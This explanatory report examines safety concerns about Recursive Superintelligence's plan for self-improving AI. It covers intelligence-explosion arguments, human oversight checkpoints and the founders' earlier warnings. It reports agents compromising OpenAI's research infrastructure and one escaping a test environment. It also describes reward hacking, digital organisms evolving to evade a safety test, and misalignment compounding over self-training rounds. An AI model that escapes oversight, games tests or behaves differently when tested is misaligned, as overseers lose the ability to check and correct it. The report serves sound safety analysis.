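# Safety Concerns About Recursive Superintelligence and Its Plan for AI That Improves Itself

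## What self-improving AI is and why it raises safety concerns

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, is an AI company with offices in San Francisco and London. It aims to build AI that keeps making itself more capable by doing AI research on itself, with little or no human involvement. The company launched on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). Alphabet's venture fund GV and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD joined it. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, leads Recursive. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) lists his seven co-founders as Jeff Clune, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Tim Rocktäschel, Tim Shi, Yuandong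 Tian, Josh Tobin and Caiming Xiong. At launch the company had a little over 25 employees and no product.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive plans to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one, and so on. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, described this as people asking today's AI to create a better child, then asking that child to create a child of its own. Zittrain added that each generation may also refine the definition of "better", so after a few generations the AI could differ a great deal from the first.

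### Good's argument

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the current debate about safety is about that condition.

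Good called the explosion unquestionable, but the premises don't justify that certainty. A machine may be able to design a better one even if each improvement is harder than the last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat this as a question of measurement in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper that Clune co-wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They use a quantity r, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rate at which good ideas become harder to find. If r is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

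Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions. The data are thin, and the calculation starts from full automation, which nobody has achieved. Progress could also be slower because training runs can take three months or more, some tasks may resist automation, and experiments need computing power. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone would not produce an explosion.

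### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good was writing about a machine that already surpassed every human, but people now use the phrase for much less capable systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI helping its own research and development, which yields better AI that helps more. By that definition, it has already begun. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint in September 2026 that developers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

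Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement much more strictly, as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds that AI has not reached that point. Yet by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Chan and colleagues report that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Whether these figures show that recursive self-improvement is under way or still some distance off depends on which definition is used.

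Other researchers define the process by what it does and leave open who takes part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it by the way improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The cycle can run through people, AI agents and automated tests together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise models a whole research organisation, which can include human researchers. This matters for safety because a company could truthfully report that people take part at every stage even as the whole process became too fast for them to steer.

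### Socher's line between improvement and the real thing

In a TechCrunch interview with Russell Brandom the day after the launch, *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), Socher strictly defined recursive self-improvement as automating the whole process of research, from having ideas to implementing and validating them. Socher said this would be most powerful when the AI applied the process to itself, and that nobody had achieved it yet. Many people, according to Socher, assume the term covers asking an AI to make anything else better, whether a machine-learning system or a letter, which Socher called "just improvement". Recursive plans to use open-ended algorithms, which search without a fixed end point and keep producing new and different results, each building on earlier ones. The founders' favourite model for this is biological evolution.

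By July Socher had made the definition more exact. In a conference talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), he described an AI that has full access to everything that goes into it, from its first training run to the software around the finished model, and updates that entire system in its next version. He also spoke of the AI's "self-awareness", meaning its ability to find and fix its own shortcomings. Socher acknowledged that Recursive's first published system, which had set records on three benchmarks in June, did not meet this definition. That system did automated AI research, in which AI proposes, runs and checks machine-learning experiments on a target that people have set, and the AI doing the research does not have to improve.

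The distinction is useful for safety, perhaps more than Socher intended. When a system improves another program, it stays the same between runs, so what its developers learned by testing it still applies. Once a system rewrites itself, those test results come from an earlier version and may not hold for the new one.

### One turn of the loop

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the article that accompanied the June results, describes a loop: propose an idea, implement it, run an experiment, validate the result, and use the lesson to choose the next experiment. Socher's stricter definition adds a step in which the system adopts the change as part of itself. For an AI system that often gets lost in long debugging jobs, one turn of the loop might go as follows.

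| Step | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Works towards a measure of "better", here the share of long debugging jobs it finishes | Choose the measure, and keep the test where the system cannot edit it |
| Idea | Studies its failures and proposes a change, such as a new kind of training data | Refuse the idea before it uses any computing time |
| Implementation | Writes the code | Read the code before it runs |
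| Experiment | Trains a trial version of itself | Block internet access, cap the budget, watch the run, halt it |
| Validation | Measures the trial version and judges whether the gain is real | Repeat the measurement on unfamiliar tasks, and red-team the trial version |
| Adoption | Replaces itself with the new version, which starts the next turn | Approve or refuse the replacement, and keep the old version to go back to |

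Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find and fix its faults. Many large developers also publish a safety framework, which is a set of rules that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Adoption is an obvious place to apply such a framework, since a fault that gets through becomes part of the system that does all the later research.

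Developers choose how many of these checkpoints to use. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", automatic tests judge the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the published work has a human on the loop.

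The large developers say that people still make the main decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But people can step in only if they notice a problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month, an agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems, and nobody found out for several days, according to Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026) in the German magazine Der Spiegel.

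Socher's definition removes people from the steps in the middle of the table, in which the system comes up with ideas, implements them and validates them. It doesn't specify who sets the target or who approves the new version, so an AI could meet the definition and still wait for a person's permission before each replacement. But that permission would provide little oversight if the person giving it could not understand what had changed. Full human oversight means that people can understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does.

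### Four worries

Critics and developers of self-improving AI share four worries: that errors in a system's goals will pass from one generation to the next, that progress will be too fast for people to check, that systems will learn to exploit the measures used to judge their success, and that one developer will gain a lead that others can't close.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and current methods do this imperfectly. Anthropic is concerned that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of later systems. Direct evidence was scarce until recently. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists "intent drift" among the risks,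 but acknowledges that earlier studies of misaligned models do not by themselves establish drift across successive updates.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) describes an experiment in which models learned from their own answers over many rounds. In each round, a model answered a request that came with a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and was then trained to give the same answer without the cue. The updated model produced the answers for the next round. Training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. On a separate test of 440 unsafe questions, one model, Qwen3 14B, complied with 31% before the training and 97% after it. Its skill at mathematics and at following instructions held up, so a developer who looked only at capability scores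 would have missed the change.

The experiment used fairly small models and a single training method, and harmless training requests picked at random did not produce the effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the models' willingness to answer harmful requests, which mainly concerns misuse, where people use a capable AI system to do harm, rather than harm from the system's own aims. Still, safe behaviour wore away over repeated rounds in which no one supplied a harmful answer.

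Speed is already a practical concern. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision just as reviewers have more decisions to get through.

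The bottleneck is also a safeguard, because as long as people insist on reading everything, the loop can go no faster than they read. The danger is that they will be tempted to stop reading or to hand the job to another AI. Anthropic already runs an automated reviewer over proposed changes, and found in retrospect that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. The reviewer is well worth having, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

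Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a system told to make a program run faster might tamper with the clock. The problem is well known to developers of ordinary AI, and Recursive encountered it in its own first results. Self-improvement makes it worse because a trick that scores well in one round can become part of the system that runs the next. The evaluator may also get worse. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that if developers revise an automated evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, each round can reinforce its blind spots.

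Chen and colleagues regard the evaluator as the field's weak point. They rank checks from formal verifiers, such as programs that confirm mathematical proofs, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that self-improvement succeeds about as well as its checks do. The most important judgement when adopting a new version is whether it is trustworthy, which is harder to verify than its speed or test scores. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that an open-ended algorithm may stop after the first round if the AI cannot tell whether its own results are good.

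The last worry is that a developer whose AI speeds up its own research would pull further ahead with every cycle, until rivals, regulators and even governments might be unable to restrain it. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and how rivals who expect this might take pre-emptive action. They also note that the spread of technology between developers could preserve some balance. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to Recursive. Anthropic expects that once AI is improving itself, the pace will depend on the supply of computing power and on how efficiently AI uses it. If so, Recursive, with $650 million, starts well behind the largest laboratories and would need a much better method to overtake them.

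## 2019 to 2025: the founders' own warnings about open-ended AI

Some of the most specific warnings about Recursive's approach came from people who later founded the company. Jeff Clune wrote or co-wrote most of them, starting when he worked at Uber's AI lab. Tim Rocktäschel contributed in 2024 as a researcher at Google DeepMind. Both wanted open-ended AI to succeed, and they described its dangers in some of the papers where they argued for building it.

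### How an open-ended algorithm works

In most machine learning, a researcher chooses a measure of success, such as the share of images a model labels correctly, and a computer adjusts the model to raise it. An open-ended algorithm has no single target like this, and typically builds new results from an archive of earlier ones.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, is a simple algorithm of this family. Antoine Cully and colleagues used it to prepare a six-legged robot for walking with broken legs, a case that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The search ran in a simulator, roughly as follows:

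1. The researchers choose how results may differ. Here it was the share of time that each of the six feet touched the ground, and every combination had its own cell in the archive.
2. The algorithm picks a gait from the archive and makes a random change to it.
3. The simulator runs the new gait, measures its speed and records which feet touched the ground.
4. If the matching cell is empty, the new gait goes in. If another gait is already there, the faster of the two stays.
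5. The algorithm returns to the second step, and any gait in the archive can be the next parent.

The fourth step selects for both novelty and quality. A slow, odd gait survives as long as it is the best of its kind, and it may be the ancestor of a very good one. Researchers call such results stepping stones. The search filled one cell that Cully's team had assumed would stay empty, for walking without any foot touching the ground. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

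Other algorithms drop the measure of quality. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, was breeding pictures on a website by choosing which images would reproduce when he noticed that the eyes of an alien face had begun to look like car wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car, which he hadn't set out to make. This led him to invent novelty search, which selects whatever differs most from what came before.

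### Clune's warning in 2019

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed using this kind of search to produce general AI, meaning AI at least as smart as people. He contrasted it with the "manual" path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then try to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn the design of the model, the way the model learns and the environments it learns in. He cited biological evolution as a precedent, since it began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind. He thought his path was more likely to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain.

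In the paper's section on safety, Clune wrote that the approach is by definition an attempt to create a "runaway process" leading to intelligence superior to our own. He was particularly worried about a sudden jump. A team might run a system for a long time with little result, then add one missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process without using more computing power. The first scientist to succeed might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a large, unexpected step. He concluded that this makes the research "more dangerous" than the manual path.

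His second concern was the AI's values. Developers have less control over an AI that a search produces than over one they assemble themselves, and the incentives that make a search succeed may also give the AI worse values. A simulated world built on ruthless competition could favour deception and violence that help agents survive. Some developers would still have a reason to build such worlds if they believed this was the fastest route. Clune also expected the resulting AI to be a very large black box, though he conceded that ordinary neural networks might become so hard to understand that the difference would hardly matter.

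He was imagining systems that start from almost nothing in simulated worlds. Later open-ended systems have often started from language models trained on human writing, which probably makes wholly alien values less likely at first. This starting point does not give developers more control over what happens after many rounds of change.

Clune asked researchers in this area to stay in constant contact with safety researchers, do safety research themselves and take precautions so that any AI they produced would have values aligned with ours. He stated these duties clearly but gave no test for when a team should stop. He published despite the danger partly because he thought society was better off knowing about the path, and partly because he found it hard to imagine that people wouldn't try it if it proved the fastest. After co-founding Recursive, he returned to the second argument, that self-improving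 AI is inevitable, in his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explained why a search built to surprise its designers is hard to constrain. They distinguished three things that can come apart:

- **The ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
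- **The explicit incentives** are the pressures the designer actually puts into the search.
- **The agent incentives** are whatever the resulting agents end up pursuing, if they are agents that can learn.

In a directed search, the explicit incentive usually follows directly from the objective, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more of a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of many results. People also acquired desires of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served survival and reproduction but now often do not. Ecoffet and colleagues compared the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but only indirectly influences what people make.

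Beyond this familiar argument about badly chosen goals, Ecoffet and colleagues argued that some divergence from an AI's original incentives may be desirable. Much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped living only to reproduce. The paper identified a possibly fundamental tension between safety researchers, who usually try to keep an AI's incentives close to those its designers specified, and supporters of open-ended search, who may want its products to outgrow them. However, an AI could outgrow its incentives in a direction people would hate, and evolution offers only one example of human-level intelligence from which to judge the odds.

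They illustrated the trade-off with two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers. Neither is an attractive model for an AI laboratory, and the authors did not know how to get most of the benefit at the least risk. They proposed research on these questions:

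| Open question | What the authors suggested trying |
|---|---|
| How predictable are the results? | Run a search for a while, copy it, and see how far the copies drift apart |
| Can a designer steer the search? | Train a controller that turns a fully specified goal into incentives for the search |
| Can people understand designs that no person made? | Develop methods that interpret new architectures automatically |
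| Where does scarce human attention help most? | Use models of human preferences to guide selection |
| Can a search avoid dangerous results without trying them out? | Ask it to fill a list of wanted cells without ever finding strong results for a list of unwanted ones |
| Does behaviour learned in simulation hold up in reality? | Train agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one |

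The fifth question is especially difficult for self-improving AI. A walking robot that crashes in a simulator does no damage, but developers generally have to build a new AI system before they can test whether it is dangerous.

Evidence from the natural world is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations and left open whether the tension could be resolved. Five years later, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) added that guidance suited to an early stage of the search can stop working as the system changes. Developers would then have to keep steering throughout the search.

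### Two cases of a search defeating its tests

The collection by Lehman and colleagues, which contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, includes examples of such failures. One involves GenProg, a program that repaired faulty software by evolving changes to the code. In one experiment, researchers scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring program then gave full marks to it and all the others.

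In the other case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a time and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. When he varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

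The test removed organisms that were fast under test conditions and left those that were fast only elsewhere, so this happened without any organism needing a notion of a test. The same could happen to an AI system that developers select over many rounds using a safety test it can tell apart from ordinary use.

Lehman and colleagues collected these stories because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such things occur. Many come from searches with a fixed score, which are not fully open-ended. The programs were tiny, and researchers usually corrected the fault once they noticed it. Still, the cases show that experienced people repeatedly failed to foresee loopholes in tests they had written themselves. Lehman and colleagues advised researchers to adopt an adversarial mindset and called for careful supervision when anyone applies these methods in the real world.

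### What Clune asked of developers and governments

Clune's most concrete demands were about advanced AI in general. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 22 others. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

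They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability, but they can't reliably show that a system lacks one, because the capability may appear under slightly different conditions. A developer should therefore make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits. Until regulation was complete, companies should publish "if-then" commitments stating what they would do if a system reached a specified dangerous capability, and outsiders should scrutinise them.

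Bengio and colleagues asked governments to protect whistleblowers, require incident reporting, and ensure that outside auditors have access to models from the start of development. They also said governments should be ready to require licences for exceptionally capable systems, restrict the systems' autonomy, and halt development until adequate protections exist.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to a young company. The authors wanted the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and light treatment for small and predictable models. A start-up's systems could be too small to get the closest scrutiny even while it worked on a method meant to take it past the largest developers. The if-then commitments fit such a company better because they depend on what its systems can do.

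### Rocktäschel and the need to keep people learning

Rocktäschel co-authored a position paper from Google DeepMind. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis led the work as equal contributors, and Rocktäschel is listed last of eight authors, a place that in machine learning often goes to a senior author. He put his name to the paper's warnings, but there is no way to tell which of them he wrote.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting the result at time *T* after seeing everything up to time *t*, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

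- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later result *T′* that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history always helps, so that E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*.

A television showing static fails the first condition because once the viewer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching to random channels fails the second because earlier channels don't help predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on who is watching. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from them.

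If a system's results become too complex for people to follow, people can no longer give it informed direction. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, the system is then no longer open-ended for them, though it might still be for a more capable AI observer. Hughes and colleagues concluded that any system worth building must keep its results understandable to human observers. They called this and their other safety requirements "minimum specifications", and wrote that people should not be striving to build a powerful system without them.

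Besides understanding the system, people would need a way to guide it, even though it often has no well-defined objective to adjust and is "increasingly unpredictable by design". The system would also have to alert them to unexpected and important results. Hughes and colleagues wrote that directing such a search without ending its open-endedness was an unsolved problem. They also suspected that some failures would be impossible to foresee, and proposed systems whose safety improves as people discover and fix new problems. That approach is sensible for failures that people can survive and correct, but it offers little protection against the irreversible loss of control that Clune and his co-authors warned about in Science.

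### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025 Clune and four colleagues put several of these ideas into a working system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It adapts the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead and adds an evolutionary archive.

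The system consisted of coding agents, each a language model plus the code that gave it tools and instructions. It began with one agent that could run commands and edit files. In each round, the algorithm chose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but leaving every agent some chance. The parent analysed its performance logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent then took a short test of ten programming tasks. It joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent. Promising agents went on to longer tests.

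After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without self-improvement and without the archive, and both versions did worse. Without self-improvement, an unchanging agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the version with no archive, a single bad change made later improvements harder. The full system recovered from such setbacks, and the lineage of its best SWE-bench agent included two temporary drops in score.

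The Polyglot results also give a rough idea of how much the search overfitted to its test tasks. The score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks used during the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over. The rest did, and the best SWE-bench agent also beat the original when the researchers gave both a different language model.

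Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits and limited network access. Agents could change only their own code, and the archive recorded every modification so that people could trace a fault and go back to an earlier version. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?*, an article for Fortune, that the agents could not alter that record. The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour, but they reported reward hacking in a side experiment, where one agent earned a perfect score without solving the underlying problem.

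The paper lists human oversight among the precautions. Researchers monitored the agents' performance and code but did not approve each change, an arrangement with a human "on the loop". The system evaluated its modifications without human intervention. Zhang and colleagues were confident that their experiments were never unsafe, but wrote that "scaled up versions" could be.

The agents could not retrain the language model or change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. These limits made the experiment safer, but Zhang and colleagues mainly gave the cost of computing as the reason for them. A single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks. They called lifting both limits promising future work. A well-funded company would have less reason to keep the limits, unless it did so for safety.

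Later researchers have already moved some of the boundaries. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor named Hyperagents made the self-modification procedure itself editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that also searches for better evaluators, because a fixed one is open to reward hacking. A new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another successor that kept its agents isolated and without network access. Its developers warned that a bad change can persist in an agent's descendants, but they ran no dedicated safety audit of the agents they evolved.

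### Which warnings a company would have to answer

Some of these warnings apply more than others to a company like Recursive. The gap between simulation and reality matters less for AI that does its research on computers, because its experiments there are real rather than simulated. Clune's fear of violent simulated worlds applies only to a company that trains AI in them.

His warning about a sudden jump applies directly. If a team may recognise success only after the fact, it has to decide beforehand which results would call for a pause and who would have the authority to order it. Deciding during a promising run would be much harder, particularly with competitors close behind.

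The company would also have to explain what its search selects for. Zhang and colleagues warned that if benchmarks leave out safety, a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. Adding a safety test to the score might not be enough, because Ofria's organisms show how a population can evolve to get around a test that looks different from ordinary conditions. Developers would have to keep at least some of the tests outside the loop and keep changing them.

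Rocktäschel and his co-authors set a further condition, that people must continue to understand what the system produces. Recursive aims for little or no human involvement, which makes this harder because researchers who take no part in the work have to learn about it in some other way. Automated testing methods that founders of the company helped develop, such as Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery, could find faults that people would miss, but people would still have to understand the findings well enough to act on them.

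If Recursive spent all of its $650 million on research and development, the one-third share that Clune endorsed for major companies would come to about $217 million. He also endorsed a standard of proof that would be harder to meet than the budget share. Under it, a company could not justify a larger experiment by pointing out that a small one in a sandbox had done no harm.

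## April and May 2026: what the company said about safety at its launch

The Financial Times' *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI* described Recursive's plans in April 2026, before the company had announced its existence. People familiar with the plans told the newspaper that Recursive ultimately hoped to create an AI system that could keep improving itself "without human intervention". Socher did not respond to a request for comment. The reporters cautioned that the idea was still at the research stage and that nobody had proved it could work over long periods.

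On 20 April, Pratty (2026) summarised the news in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m* for Sifted, a site that covers European start-ups. In the line under the headline, the phrase had become "without human involvement". This was the strongest description of the human role, and it appeared three weeks before Recursive published its own.

### The promise to "prioritize safety"

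Recursive announced itself on 13 May in a post on X, part of which appears in Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The same sentences were on Recursive's home page on 21 May, along with a short passage about safety. The passage consists of a promise, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety", and a statement that the company must make sure its system helps humanity flourish by maximising the benefits while reducing the risks. Elsewhere on the page, Recursive mentioned safety only in passing, writing that the benefits of "safely creating" such an advance cannot be overstated and that it was time to "massively scale up safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI".

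Prioritising safety means choosing it when it conflicts with something else, such as speed, but Recursive gave no example of what it would give up. "Reducing risks" also sets no level that the company has to reach, since a developer could reduce a very large risk and still leave a large one. The Science paper that Clune co-wrote had gone further, calling for evidence that a developer's plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

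The home page is partly a recruitment notice, so readers wouldn't expect a full safety case there. Still, Recursive called the potential benefits "astronomical" and named no risks, although Clune had been describing the risks of this approach in print since 2019. The line about scaling up is also hard to reconcile with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, in which Clune and his colleagues warned that larger versions of their self-improving system could be unsafe. Recursive may have had good reasons to think it could scale up safely, but it didn't give them in the announcement.

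In its standard description of itself, Recursive also says it creates AI that "conducts experiments on how to safely improve itself". GV, the lead investor, used almost the same phrase at the launch in *Recursive Superintelligence*. The company was still using the description in July, when Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS* announced a computing deal.

The phrase is ambiguous. The experiments could be about safety, in which case the AI would look for ways of changing itself that keep it safe, and people would need an independent way to check its answers. Or "safely" could just describe how the company intends to work, which adds nothing to the promise on the home page.

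GV described a system that learns to identify its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. The benchmarks matter more for safety than any of the promises above, because choosing them is the first point at which people can control a self-improvement loop, and this design would give that choice to the system. Recursive's home page does not mention benchmarks, so the evidence for this part of the plan is an investor's account.

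Others repeated the promise without adding to it. DCVC, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, wrote on its *Recursive Superintelligence* page that the company hoped to contribute to human flourishing "while at the same time prioritizing safety". The World Economic Forum's company profile, also titled *Recursive Superintelligence*, uses the phrase "safe, recursive self-improvement". Investors have a financial interest in the company, and profiles of this kind usually follow a company's own account, so neither page is independent evidence of what Recursive was doing about safety.

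### How much people would still do

On its home page, Recursive said that human scientists had so far made the discoveries in AI, and that AI-driven processes replace hand-designed methods as computing power and data grow. The company "embraces the logical conclusion" of that trend. This implies that people will contribute fewer of the ideas, but it does not specify who will approve the results. The launch announcement does not claim that Recursive's AI will improve itself without human involvement.

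Socher, journalists and investors used more definite wording. Socher did so first, in an interview with the interview website Thought Economics, where he said Recursive believed AI could improve itself with "much, much less human intervention" than at any other laboratory. You.com, the AI search company Socher also runs, dates the interview to 27 March in *What Does It Actually Take to Build AI That Works?* (2026).

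A New York Times article on the launch, reprinted in Malaysia by The Star as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, reported that many leading researchers expected AI to improve itself soon with "little or no help from human developers", and that Socher had founded Recursive to pursue this goal. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* included "entirely without human involvement" in its general definition of recursive self-improvement. USVC, an investment fund, used a looser phrase in *Investing in Recursive*, an undated note that was online by 6 June.

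These phrases would mean quite different things for human oversight:

| Wording | Who used it | What it would mean for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| "entirely without human involvement" | NDTV, about the field | Nobody sets the goal, reviews a change or approves a new version |
| "without human intervention" | Financial Times, from people familiar with the plans | People may watch, but they don't correct or stop anything |
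| "little or no help from human developers" | The Star, about the field | People supply few of the ideas, though the system may still need their permission |
| "without continuous input from human researchers" | DCVC | People can review the work at intervals |
| "without a person at every step" | USVC | People can keep some checkpoints, such as approval of each new version, and drop others |
| "much, much less human intervention" | Socher | Some intervention remains, with no stated minimum |
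| AI that can "increasingly take on its own research" | World Economic Forum | The human share shrinks, and nothing fixes where it ends up |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing two roles people have in research, contributing ideas and labour and deciding what happens next. "Help" and "input" mostly refer to the first role, while "intervention" can refer to either. Recursive's statements at launch fit an arrangement in which AI does nearly all the labour, whether or not a person approves each new version.

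The Financial Times' report is also ambiguous about how Recursive would use the system. It describes a system that would be able to run without intervention, but the company could still choose to intervene, and it had not announced whether it would fully use this ability.

The large developers Socher compared Recursive with were also handing more of their research to AI, so the company has to keep reducing human intervention if it means to stay well below their level. This doesn't make the work unsafe by itself, since Recursive could automate jobs that have little to do with control. But the comparison gives the company a reason to keep removing people and sets no minimum level of human intervention.

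How much protection DCVC's moderate-sounding wording offers depends on how long the system runs between reviews. The New York Times article describes open-ended systems that can pursue goals set by researchers for days, months or even years. If a system replaced itself once a day and people reviewed it once a month, there would be about thirty new versions between reviews, and a fault in the second could have affected all the later ones. If the system replaced itself only twice a year, a monthly review would be quite thorough.

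The USVC note compares Recursive's approach to the compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Compilers spared people from writing machine code by hand, which led to more programming. The analogy works reasonably well for labour but poorly for control, because a compiler translates a program that a person has already chosen. It doesn't decide what the next program should be or rebuild itself to write it.

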